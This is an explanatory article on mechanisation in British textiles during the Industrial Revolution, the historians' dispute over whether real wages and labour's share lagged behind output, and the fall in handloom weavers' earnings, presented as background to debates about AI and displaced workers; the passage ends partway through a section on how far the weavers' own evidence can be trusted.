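# The Industrial Revolution as evidence about AI and displaced workers: average gains and who paid for them

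## What happened when British textiles were mechanised, and why is it cited in debates about AI?

The Industrial Revolution was the change from making goods by hand in homes and small workshops to making them with powered machines in factories. It began in Britain around 1760, and cotton textiles changed first and fastest. By about 1840 the average British worker produced a good deal more, but the average wage, measured by what it could buy, had risen little. Several hundred thousand people who had spun yarn or woven cloth by hand lost most or all of what they earned from it. Economic historians still disagree about the size of those losses and their causes. Economists and officials now use the episode to think about what AI might do to workers.

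### How people made cloth around 1760

Before mechanisation, workers made cloth from loose fibre, usually wool, flax or cotton. They cleaned the fibre and combed it straight, a spinner drew it out and twisted it into yarn on a spinning wheel, and a weaver interlaced the yarn on a handloom. The warp threads, which run the length of the cloth, hang under tension and have to be strong, while the weft threads that cross them can be softer. This difference mattered later because the earliest spinning machines could each make only one of the two kinds of yarn.

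Most of the work took place in workers' homes, under what historians call the putting-out system. The economic historian Joyce Burnette attributes this system to the cost of materials, which few spinners or weavers could afford. A merchant supplied the fibre or yarn and paid the worker a set price for each finished piece. In weaving, contemporaries called this merchant a "manufacturer". The economic historian Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that a good male weaver, working five days a week with Mondays off, made around 3,060 yards of a standard printing cloth in a year.

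Most weavers were men, while spinners were almost all women and children. Spinners were far more numerous, since it could take as many as ten to supply one weaver with yarn. The historian Benjamin Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that there were about 700,000 spinners around 1770, or 8% of the British population. Much of the spinning was part-time work that women fitted around the harvest and other jobs. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, compare it to work on a modern zero-hours contract, because a spinner had work only when a local merchant delivered fibre.

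Cotton was a small part of this. Even the fabrics people called "cottons" were mostly mixtures, typically with a cotton weft on a linen warp (Styles 2017, *What was Cotton?*).

### The order in which the machines arrived

Between 1760 and 1780 inventors in Lancashire, in the north-west of England, produced three machines for spinning cotton. James Hargreaves, a weaver, built the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. It was a small hand-turned frame in which clamps did the work of the spinner's fingers, so one person could run a row of spindles. Its yarn was soft and suitable only for weft, the crosswise threads in cloth. The jenny did not at first take work out of the home. By one estimate from 1784, two thirds of jennies were in workers' houses.

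Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, required a factory. It drew out the fibre between rollers, ran continuously on water power and made a hard, tightly twisted yarn. British weavers could use this yarn as warp, which allowed them to make cloth entirely of cotton. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined features of the jenny and the water frame. It could spin warp or weft, and much finer yarn than either. The earliest mules were hand-powered and often stood in homes or converted buildings, but by the mid-1790s mill owners were installing power-assisted versions in purpose-built factories. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) brings together the surviving counts of spindles. Jennies had 82% of spindles in 1784, and mules had 90% in 1811. The 1811 count came from Crompton, who was seeking compensation from Parliament and may have understated the other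 machines.

According to the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. It took 2,000 hours with the mule of 1780, 1,000 with a 100-spindle mule around 1790, and 300 with the power-assisted mules of about 1795. Schneider estimates a productivity rise of the same order, more than a hundredfold, from 1760 to 1830.

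The path between those endpoints is less certain. Maw and colleagues collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery and concluded that historians have overstated the gains from replacing the spinning wheel with the first machines. They argue that the larger gains came later, from improvements that made the machines bigger and faster and reduced the number of people needed to run them. If they are right, hand spinners competed for decades with machine spinning that kept getting cheaper, rather than facing a single sudden shock. Mill owners also extended the new methods beyond cotton, reaching wool, flax and silk by 1795, according to Styles.

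Cheap yarn was at first very good for weavers, because nobody had yet built a loom that could replace them. Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution* reconstructs the inflation-adjusted price of a standard printing cloth. In the early 1780s the cloth sold for 49 shillings, of which about 43 went on yarn and 6 on weaving. By the late 1790s it sold for only 31 shillings, but the amount left for the weaver and the manufacturer after paying for yarn had risen to 11. People moved into the trade, including some former spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson count 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820.

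The power loom, driven by water or steam, took much longer to perfect. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built one in the mid-1780s and then spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable design. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a usable loom in 1803. Allen estimates that its effective speed was 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. Mills could still make money with it by running it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hiring women to operate it for less than a handloom weaver earned. A new machine for preparing the warp also let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms. Richard Roberts's improvements in 1822 raised the speed to about 76 passes a minute, and by 1836 looms had reached about 100.

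Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. So for roughly a generation, factories spun the yarn and people at home wove it. Handloom weavers' earnings were falling well before 1820, when only about 11,000 people worked in power-loom weaving, so the power loom probably does not fully explain the fall.

Historians disagree about why inventors turned to these machines when they did. Allen argues that the hand trades had become expensive. In his account, weavers earned so much in the boom years that even a poor power loom was worth building, and he thinks rising spinners' wages had earlier made the jenny and the water frame worth building too. Humphries and Schneider reply that hand spinners never earned as much as commentators of the time believed. Styles notes that neither side has the most relevant evidence, wage figures for cotton spinning in Lancashire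 before the jenny, so the argument about spinning remains open.

### The size of the cotton boom

In the early 1780s the cotton industry produced about 1% of British GDP. Acemoglu and Johnson give its share as 4–5% in 1805–1807 and 7–8% in 1811–1813. Cotton's share of the value of British exports rose from 6% in 1784–1786 to 42% in 1814–1816. Imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in weight a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Much of it came from the United States, where enslaved people grew it. Allen (2014) writes in *Cotton* that by the 1830s the industry employed 425,000 people, 16% of all jobs in British manufacturing.

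These figures are remarkable for one industry, but they also mean that more than nine tenths of the economy lay outside it. Harley argues that cotton was too small, and too weakly linked to other trades, to speed up national growth much in the early decades. Cheap shirts and curtains benefited the people who bought them but did not make farm labourers or carpenters more productive.

### Four terms and three claims

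A real wage is money pay divided by the price of what workers buy. If pay doubles and the cost of bread, rent and clothing doubles too, the real wage is unchanged. Output per worker is national output, adjusted for prices, divided by the number of people at work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital and land. If output per worker rises by half and the real wage stays the same, a labour share of 60% falls to 40%, provided the same price index adjusts both.

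A displaced worker is someone whose work a machine takes over or makes nearly worthless, whether or not that person becomes unemployed. A weaver still using a handloom in 1830, working longer hours for a fraction of the old pay, was displaced by this definition, even though a modern unemployment survey would have counted the weaver as employed.

Average wages can rise even when some workers lose much of their income, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 workers each earn 20 shillings a week and prices do not change. After a machine is introduced, 90 of them earn 22 shillings, and the other ten, who used to do the machine's work, earn 8. Total pay rises from 2,000 shillings to 2,060, so the average wage rises 3%, from 20 shillings to 20.6. The median worker is 10% better off, but a tenth of the workers have lost 60% of their income. The average would have risen by the same amount if every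 worker had received a 3% raise.

Suppose output per worker rose by 15% over the same years. The average wage then grew, but much more slowly than output. Suppose also that twenty years later the ten workers who lost out have died or stopped working, and ten young people have taken new jobs at 22 shillings. The average wage is now 22 shillings, 10% above where it started, but none of the recovery went to those ten workers.

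Debates about the Industrial Revolution often merge three claims that the example keeps apart.

- Average wages lagged behind output. Allen (2016), in *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions*, finds almost no rise in the average real wage before about 1840 while output per worker climbed, a period he has named Engels' pause. This could be true even if nobody's pay had fallen.
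- Some groups lost income outright. The handloom weavers are the best-known case, with money wages that more than halved between 1806 and 1820. This could be true even if the average wage had kept pace with output.
- The people who lost were not the people who later gained. Spinners had lived all over the country, while the mills clustered in a few districts. By Schneider's count the new factory jobs employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and men and boys held more than half of them. Among the gainers Allen identifies are Lancashire building labourers, whose real earnings doubled by 1850.

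Each claim requires a different kind of evidence. National wage and output series help show whether average pay lagged, but records of particular trades are needed to show an outright loss. Showing that the losers and the gainers were different people means knowing who they were, where they lived and what other work was open to them, and for women in this period the records are sparse.

### The episode in debates about AI

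People who write about AI cite this episode partly because of its scale. Schneider calls hand spinning the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined, and a 2023 working paper by Schneider and Hillary Vipond argues that the First Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for the changes now under way. The episode is also old enough for historians to trace both the losses and the later rise in living standards, so people with different expectations of AI can cite it. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a research brief from May 2026, presents the weavers as workers who did not benefit from rising productivity. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* contrasts them with the spinners, many of whom it says found work in weaving, though Schneider's evidence on the spinners is much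 bleaker. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the IMF's magazine, compares AI with steam, electricity and computing, and asks whether it will mainly replace workers in their existing tasks or also create new ones.

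## How far did wages lag behind output?

The most often quoted figures, from Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), are that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while the average real wage rose by 12%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, the German socialist whose *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Economic historians have since revised both numbers. Some think wages rose three or four times as much as Allen estimated, which would mean they hardly lagged at all. Others accept that purchasing power lagged but doubt that workers' share of national income fell.

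### Allen's estimate

Allen used the series that historians relied on most at the time. He compared estimates of GDP, the value of everything a country produces, by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley with Charles Feinstein's index of real wages. Real wages grew more slowly than output per worker between 1780 and 1840, but faster between 1840 and 1900, when they rose 123% and output per worker rose 90%. By 1900 output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and real wages were about 2.5 times theirs, so wages had recovered most of the lost ground. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was already 55 when wages began to catch up in 1840.

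Allen's figures by period, in growth per year, are as follows.

| Period | Real wage | Output per worker | Part due to total factor productivity | Part due to capital per worker | Part due to land per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.39% | 0.26% | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.00% | 0.63% | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| 1830–1860 | 0.86% | 1.12% | 0.94 | 0.37 | −0.19 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.61% | 1.03% | 0.89 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

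The last three columns add up to the growth in output per worker. Total factor productivity is the growth that extra labour, capital and land cannot account for, and economists usually take it as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organisation. The land column is negative because the workforce grew faster than the farmed area.

In these figures, wages lagged mainly between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow. From 1830 to 1860 wages rose more slowly than output per worker, and Allen places most of that shortfall near the start of the period. Before 1800, real wages grew slightly faster than output per worker.

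The gap appears in labour's share of national income, which by Allen's calculation fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, then recovered by about 1900. Landowners' share drifted down over the century, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. The profit rate, meaning a year's profits divided by the value of the capital stock, rose from near 10% in the late eighteenth century to 15% in the early nineteenth and more than 20% by mid-century. Capital's share includes mill owners' profits, income from housing, railway earnings, and whatever the owners of small firms made beyond what a salaried employee would have earned for the same work.

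Business records partly support these profit rates. Harley's work on cotton firms implies returns of 9–13% in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The historian Pat Hudson found returns of 12–16% for wool and worsted firms in the 1850s. Only about half of those firms' capital was buildings and machinery, and the rest was trade credit, so Allen estimates that the buildings and machinery returned over 20%.

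### How historians build these figures

The British government published no national accounts in this period, so historians have to assemble each series from fragments.

To estimate real wages, historians start with money wages in particular trades. Feinstein relied largely on trade-by-trade wage histories compiled by two earlier statisticians, A. L. Bowley and G. H. Wood. Historians then average these wages, weighting each trade by the number of people in it, and divide the result by a price index. The index averages the price changes of the goods a working family bought, weighting each by its share of the family's spending. In Feinstein's index, food and drink make up about 76% of spending, including about 30% for bread and flour, while rent makes up 11% and clothing 8%.

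Historians who agree on every price and wage can still reach different estimates of living standards, because the estimates depend heavily on the share of spending assigned to each good. Clark's 2005 index, the main rival to Feinstein's, gave bread and flour together only 18.5%, compared with Feinstein's 30%. If the price of bread and flour doubled and nothing else changed, the cost of living would rise by 30% with Feinstein's weight and by 18.5% with Clark's, so the same money wage would buy 23% less or 16% less.

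Feinstein's wage series covers only manual workers. To include salaried and self-employed people, Allen raised it by 14% throughout, assuming that their earnings kept a constant ratio to those of manual workers. This adjustment does not change the growth rate of the series, so it would understate the growth of average earnings if clerks and shopkeepers had pulled ahead of labourers, as the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson once argued. Later work persuaded most specialists that relative pay stayed fairly stable.

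Output is even harder to measure. Allen's GDP series rests on estimates for 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860. He interpolated the years between, which smooths out booms and slumps. One of those interpolated years is 1840, where his headline comparison ends. Census figures for the number of people at work begin in 1801, and Allen assumed that the same proportion of the population worked in 1760. He also did not adjust for longer working years, and he notes that some of the measured rise in output per worker may come from people working more.

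All of these errors carry over into Allen's profit figures, because he calculated profits by subtracting wages and land rents from GDP. Suppose GDP is 100, wages are 60 and rents are 16, which leaves profits of 24. If wages were really 63, profits were only 21, so a 5% error in wages produces an error of about 13% in profits.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used Allen's method to recalculate the growth in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 and got 39% instead of 46%. He was in a good position to check, since the method starts from GDP estimates he had made with Harley. He also points out that the 12% rise in real wages comes from Feinstein's original index. Allen's own calculations used a revised price index, which gives 18%. Together, these changes shrink the gap between output and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21 without any new evidence.

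### The dispute over prices

Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) put the gain for an average working-class family at under 15% over the seventy years from the 1780s to the 1850s, after adjusting for unemployment, the number of dependants each worker supported and the costs of living in towns. Its new estimates of earnings and living costs overturned the optimistic view that prevailed in the early 1980s. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had argued in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850 and that this settled most of the debate.

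Gregory Clark, an economic historian, revived the optimistic case in publications from 2001 onward. Crafts puts the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5% on Clark's figures, almost four times the rise on Feinstein's. The two series diverge mostly after the Napoleonic Wars. For 1815 to 1851, Acemoglu and Johnson find a gain of 51% with Clark's series, 21% with Feinstein's and 25% with Allen's.

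These series have nearly the same money wages and differ almost entirely in prices. Feinstein and Allen estimate that the cost of living reached a high peak around 1815, while Clark estimates a much smaller peak and a rapid fall after 1820.

Allen compared Clark's and Feinstein's price indices item by item in *Pessimism Preserved*, a 2007 working paper. He accepted that Clark's rent series, which uses what tenants of charity-owned housing paid, was better than Feinstein's. He also agreed with Clark that clothing prices should come from actual purchases, whereas Feinstein had inferred them from the cost of wool and cotton cloth. But he rejected Clark's treatment of bread.

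Part of that argument is about how much weight to give bread. Clark averaged estimates from surviving household budgets, which put bread and flour at 30–38% of spending, with the 12.5% given in Jacob Vanderlint's 1734 pamphlet. Allen objected that the pamphlet was a political argument and could not serve as a source on household spending. He also checked how much wheat each weight implied people ate. Clark's implied far less than the country had available, and Feinstein's somewhat more. Allen settled on 28.5%. Clark's later versions raised the weight to roughly Feinstein's level or above, which looks like a concession.

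Clark has not conceded to Allen on the price of bread. He estimated it from the price of wheat because he suspected that bakers had changed the quality of their loaves. He thinks the cheap bread of the 1770s and 1780s was of poor quality, so the price of a decent loaf rose less in the following decades than the records suggest, and real wages rose more. Allen replied that the recorded prices are for a standard loaf whose quality was defined by law. He attributed the fall in the price of bread relative to wheat to better milling, more competition among millers, and a 1757 legal reform that ended a system in which local magistrates set mark-ups that favoured bakers. Clark had supported his method with the accounts of the Navy's bakeries, where wheat made up 92% of the cost, but those accounts left out the cost of buildings and ovens, which was large for the small shops where most people bought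 their bread.

Retail prices for a legally defined loaf seem to be better evidence than a bread price calculated from the price of wheat, and Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen for that reason. Allen's combined index is much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's.

Estimates of real wage growth depend on the choice of wage data as well as prices. In 2023, Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda proposed measuring national wages from farm wages, adjusted for population movement between counties. Acemoglu and Johnson report that real wages on this measure rose by 8% between 1770 and 1833 with Allen's prices and by 13% with Clark's. Feinstein's economy-wide wage series gives 21% for the same years, and Clark's gives 40%. The farm-based measure probably misses some of what people gained by leaving farm work for better-paid jobs, which may explain part of the difference.

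### The dispute over national income

Clark also argues that output grew more slowly. From the two claims together, he concludes that manual workers' real incomes rose much more than output per head, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution.

The argument depends heavily on what Britain's national income was in 1801. The standard estimate, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, is £232 million. It measures property owners' income using returns from a recently introduced income tax. Clark thinks property owners evaded more of the tax than Deane and Cole allowed for, which would mean that national income was already much higher in 1801 and grew less afterwards. On Clark's figures, output per person rose by 29% from 1760 to 1860, compared with 73% on Crafts's.

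Clark's evidence of tax evasion is that rents in the records of the Charity Commission, which reported on property owned by charities, exceed those in the tax assessments. Allen answers that the charity figures record new lettings. Prices and rents were rising quickly during the war with France, so a lease signed in 1801 cost more than the average lease. Many existing leases dated from years when rents were lower. Three writers of the time estimated national income at around £204 million, £243 million and £241 million (the last scaled up to include Scotland), close to Deane and Cole's estimate. If growth had been as slow as Clark thinks, textiles would account for all productivity growth, but historians have documented gains in iron, canals, shipping and agriculture.

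Allen's objections to Clark's GDP estimate look stronger than his objections to Clark's price index, which had real improvements. When Allen used Clark's wage series in his own calculations, the pause in wage growth became shorter and shallower but did not disappear, and labour's share of income still fell. So the claim that workers gained more than anyone else depends on Clark's GDP figures as well as his prices.

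### Pay measured in what workers buy and in what they produce

Allen's fall in the labour share has another difficulty, which concerns the choice of prices and would remain even if everyone agreed about bread.

Suppose money pay rises by 20%, the prices of the goods the country produces rise by 5%, and the cost of what workers buy rises by 15%. Workers can then buy about 4% more (1.20/1.15 ≈ 1.04), while employers pay about 14% more relative to the prices of the goods they sell (1.20/1.05 ≈ 1.14). Crafts calls pay adjusted for the cost of what workers buy "real consumption earnings" and pay adjusted for the prices of national output "real product wages".

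Consumption earnings are the right measure of living standards, but the labour share should be judged by product wages, because wages come out of what the country's products sell for. If output per worker in the example also rose by 14%, labour's share of national income would not change, even though workers could buy only 4% more.

The two measures can diverge when a country does not consume everything it makes. British mills exported much of their cloth, and the price of cloth was falling fast. Workers spent most of their money on food and rent, and only about 8% on clothing. Britain also had to export more and more to pay for the same imports. An index of what a given quantity of its exports could buy abroad fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, so foreign customers got much of the benefit of cheap cotton.

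Allen had no yearly price index for national output. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published one in 2015, along with yearly estimates of GDP, and Crafts used both. He kept Feinstein's money wages and Allen's cost of living, so his results do not depend on accepting the optimists' figures. He set 1770 at 100.

| Year | Consumption earnings | Product wages | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
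| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1800 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 113.8 |
| 1820 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 115.9 |
| 1830 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 124.7 |
| 1840 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 143.9 |
| 1850 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 154.3 |
| 1860 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 164.1 |

Workers' purchasing power still lagged behind their output. By 1840, output per worker was 44% above its 1770 level and consumption earnings were 27% above theirs. But this gap is much smaller than in Allen's version, and it had mostly closed by 1850. Product wages fell behind output per worker before 1800 but caught up by 1830.

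The labour share can be calculated from these columns because it moves with the ratio of the product wage to output per worker. Crafts takes a starting share of 55.8% in 1800 from Allen's data. Between 1800 and 1840, product wages rose by a factor of 1.342 and output per worker by a factor of 1.265. Multiplying 55.8 by 1.342 and dividing by 1.265 gives a share of 59.2% in 1840. Using consumption earnings instead would give 51%, close to Allen's result. Most of the fall in the labour share between 1800 and 1840 therefore seems to come from adjusting wages by the cost of living when the calculation needed the price of output.

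Crafts sets out the labour shares that different methods produce, including Allen's in ten-year averages.

| Year | Allen | Crafts | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 60.9% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

In Crafts's figures, the share of profits in national income still rose, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860. The profit rate rose from 9.8% to 16.9%, less than the doubling Allen found. Land's share of income fell by almost as much as the profit share rose, from 21.8% to 8.5%, which Crafts describes as a shift from the old rich to the new rich. If there was a pause, meaning a fall in labour's share, he would place it in the late eighteenth century.

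Allen anticipated part of this objection by also calculating the labour share at current prices, which needs no price index. He found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Both men used Feinstein's money wages, so the remaining disagreement must be mainly about how fast national income in money terms grew after 1800. Allen took his figures from Deane and Cole, with some revision, and Crafts took his from Broadberry and colleagues. Crafts probably has the stronger case. The newer GDP estimates draw on more evidence, and Allen's own later work from social tables (lists that contemporaries drew up of the number of families in each class and their incomes) gives a labour share of 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. An independent estimate for 1856 is 57.8%.

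Crafts also finds that there was less growth to share than people tend to suppose. Output per worker rose by only 16% from 1770 to 1820. For 1800–1830, the centre of Engels' pause, he estimates that it grew by 0.31% a year, half Allen's rate. Consumption earnings grew by 0.15% a year in that period, so they fell behind output by about a quarter as much each year as in Allen's table. Crafts estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.38% a year over the same period. A second method, which adds up the growth in wages, profits and rents, gives 0.54%. The difference gives a fair idea of how imprecise the data are, but neither figure is high.

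Even together, the newly mechanised trades were too small to move the national figures much. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of British workers in 1851. Steam engines were expensive to run because the early low-pressure models burned a lot of coal, and Britain had only about 165,000 steam horsepower in 1830. Crafts calculates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Crafts (2021) reviews the wider research in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* and concludes that productivity accelerated gradually. He thinks slow wage growth may even count as a good outcome, given how quickly the population was growing.

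Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019), a history of automation, presented Allen's figures of 46% and 12% as a warning about AI. Crafts replies that economists who want a historical case of rapid labour-saving technology cutting deeply into the labour share will have to look elsewhere. He accepts that machines ruined some workers and calls the effect on them devastating, but his claim is about how national income was divided. Even in his own figures, workers' purchasing power lagged behind output for most of the period.

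### Day wages and yearly incomes

All of these estimates either measure pay for a given amount of work or depend on an assumption about how much people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) argue in *Unreal wages?* that this assumption has long misled historians.

The most plentiful wage records are payments to day labourers, which seldom show how many days a labourer worked in a year. The usual solution is to multiply the day wage by 250, which corresponds to a five-day week with two weeks' holiday. The scattered direct evidence suggests a shorter year for some medieval workers, about 165 days, and a longer one during the Industrial Revolution, for which Hans-Joachim Voth's estimates run as high as 330. If the working year grew longer, assuming 250 days throughout will overstate early incomes and understate later ones.

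Humphries and Weisdorf looked instead at men hired and paid by the year. They collected 6,800 yearly payments to unskilled men in England between 1260 and 1850, leaving out anyone with managerial duties. About half the payments come from the midlands, a third from the south and the rest from the north. Many of these men also received board and lodging, which are hard to value. Humphries and Weisdorf priced them with a standard basket that Allen devised for comparing living standards, containing 2,500 calories of food a day plus clothing, fuel, light and rent. Where employers paid cash in place of board, the amounts match the basket's value fairly well, though they tend to be slightly higher. By 1850 cash made up about 70% of a yearly worker's pay, so the valuation matters less for the later decades.

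To generalise from these men to other workers, the study assumes that workers could move between yearly and daily employment. If a man on a yearly contract received the equivalent of 300 shillings and a day labourer earned a shilling a day, the labourer must have worked about 300 days, or one arrangement would have attracted all the workers. On this reasoning, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

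The resulting yearly incomes rose from about 1600 with only small setbacks until a larger one in the late eighteenth century, during the war with France. Crafts calculates that they imply a gain of 35% between 1780 and 1840. His revised figure for output per worker over those years is 38%, so on this evidence wages nearly kept pace with output. Humphries and Weisdorf say their series challenges the idea of Engels' pause. They estimate that the labour share was below 60% in early industrialisation and recovered to about 65% towards the end of the Industrial Revolution. They calculated the trend in that share themselves, but set its level at 60% in 1800 to agree with Allen. They also adjust pay by the cost of living, so Crafts's point about product prices applies to them too, and correcting for it would probably raise their labour share further.

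There are some reasons for caution. The 6,800 payments cover almost six centuries, fewer than 12 a year on average. Using yearly servants' pay to estimate day labourers' incomes assumes that a labourer who wanted 300 days of work could find them, and a yearly contract gave a security that casual work did not. If labourers were often without work in winter, their incomes rose less than those of the men in the sample. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these wage data to Feinstein's.

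If Humphries and Weisdorf are right, though, the gain came partly from working more days. A man who earned a third more by giving up his free days had more money, but his pay per day had risen much less. Some of the growth in output per worker would also have come from longer working years. The study is therefore good evidence that workers' incomes did not stand still while output grew, but much weaker evidence that machines raised what workers earned per hour.

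### Points that all sides accept

None of the main series shows a lower average real wage at the end of the Industrial Revolution than at the beginning. The dispute is over whether wages grew slowly or very slowly. Even Clark's estimate of 46.5% growth between 1780 and 1840 works out at about 0.6% a year, well under half the rate Allen gives for 1860–1900.

Historians also reasonably agree about timing. Feinstein, Clark and Allen all find that real wages were roughly flat up to 1815. Acemoglu and Johnson date the start of growth to the 1810s on Clark's series and to the middle or late 1820s on the other two, and they describe steady growth from the mid or late 1830s as close to a consensus. All three series therefore include decades in which the average worker gained little, and they differ by ten or fifteen years on when that period ended. Historians also accept that a real wage index leaves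 out things that mattered to workers, such as disease and crowding in the new industrial towns.

The choice of price index matters least for the workers whom machines replaced. Acemoglu and Johnson calculated cotton workers' real pay using both Allen's prices and Clark's, and handloom weavers' earnings fell steeply after 1806 on either measure.

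## What happened to the handloom weavers?

A British cotton weaver working a handloom earned about 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. These estimates are by G. H. Wood, one of the two statisticians whose wage histories Feinstein used, and Acemoglu and Johnson rely on them heavily. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week over the same years. Historians agree that the weavers' pay collapsed, but they disagree about how much of the fall the power loom caused, because most of it came before the machine was common.

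### The boom years

Cheap machine-spun yarn started the boom in handloom weaving. *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (Chapman, 1904) reports that British imports of raw cotton more than quadrupled between 1781 and 1791. William Radcliffe, a manufacturer who employed weavers at the time, described people knocking windows into barns and cart-houses to make room for looms. He remembered weavers' homes with silver sugar tongs and a clock in a mahogany case, and said many families kept a cow. A witness told a parliamentary committee in 1834 that some weavers had earned about £100 a year in 1790, or roughly 38 shillings a week.

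Chapman accepts this account for weavers of fine cloth, such as muslin and cambric, but not for weavers of fustian, a coarse, heavy cloth. In August 1793 the Oldham diarist Rowbottom wrote that fustian weavers could hardly earn the necessities of life. Chapman suggests that fashion had moved towards fine goods, that people who failed at fine work turned to coarse cloth, and that anyone could learn coarse weaving quickly. Fustian weavers were therefore in distress ten years before William Horrocks patented a usable power loom.

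Historians also date the weavers' good years differently, with Acemoglu and Johnson putting them at about 1780 to 1800 and Allen at 1793 to 1814. Allen's dates differ partly because he estimated weavers' incomes a second way, from the price of cloth. He subtracted the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's costs and income from the price of a piece, then multiplied the remainder by the number of pieces a good weaver could finish in a week. By this estimate, weavers earned about as much as building labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s, then earned more for about twenty years.

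High pay drew people in. A loom cost little, the work fitted around household duties, and a beginner could soon make plain cloth. Wood counted 164,000 handloom weavers in cotton in 1801, about 50% more than in 1788. Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), the standard study of the Lancashire trade, warns that the early figures are poor but thinks 200,000 to 250,000 is about right for the peak.

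### How far pay fell

The size of the fall depends on the starting date. Money earnings fell 59% between 1806, when Wood's yearly series begins, and 1820, and were down 69% by 1830. But 1806 was not the peak. In some accounts, weavers made 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week in the best years, which implies a fall of 79% by 1820. The 40 shillings probably describes good weavers of fine cloth, so it is a less reliable base than Wood's average for 1806. After adjusting for prices, Acemoglu and Johnson find that earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, and to about a quarter of their golden-age level.

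The parliamentary committee that examined weavers' petitions in 1834 and 1835 calculated how much food a weaver's pay would buy. Chapman reproduces its figures.

| Years | Weekly pay | Food it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 281 lb |
| 1804–1811 | 20s | 238 lb |
| 1811–1818 | 14s 7d | 131 lb |
| 1818–1825 | 8s 9d | 108 lb |
| 1825–1832 | 6s 4d | 83 lb |
| 1832–1834 | 5s 6d | 83 lb |

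The committee assumed a weaver spent a quarter of his pay on each of four foods: flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. In the first period, his whole wage could buy 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, which average 281. Potatoes were so cheap that they make up nearly three quarters of the weight, so the last column mostly tracks their price. This index is crude, but it moves in the same direction as the modern ones. Between the first period and the last, the amount of food a weaver's wage could buy fell by 70%, and his money pay fell by 79%.

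Weavers also worked longer for this money. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the general impression that by the 1830s weavers worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. If so, their hourly pay fell even more than their weekly pay.

Near Colne, in east Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, about 23 in 1820 and 12 in 1833. After rent and loom repairs, it had about 47, 18 and 8 shillings left for everything else. Prices fell after 1815, so the family's purchasing power fell less than its money income. For Manchester, Hansard, the published record of debates in Parliament, reports a survey that John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and MP, presented in December 1837. It covered 876 weaving families, with 3,274 members and 1,740 looms. The families averaged about 7 shillings and 7 pence a week. After rent, fuel, soap and candles, they had 10½ pence a week per person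 for food and clothing.

Handloom weavers made up so much of the cotton industry that the fall in their pay pulled down the industry's average. In 1806 there were 184,000 weavers at 240 pence and 90,000 factory workers at 121 pence, an average of 201 pence. In 1820 there were 240,000 weavers at 99 pence and 126,000 factory workers at 124 pence, an average of 108 pence. Average money pay fell by 46% in the most innovative industry in the country, even though factory workers' money pay rose slightly. The change in the mix of jobs explains almost none of this fall, because the 1820 average would have been 200 pence if weavers had still earned 240.

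### How far to trust the weavers' evidence

Much of the detail about weavers' poverty comes from official inquiries that the weavers had asked for, and Bythell points out that petitioners had a reason to exaggerate. A Bolton petition in 1834 carried 10,000 signatures, according to Hansard, and 12,000 weavers in Perth sent another the next year.

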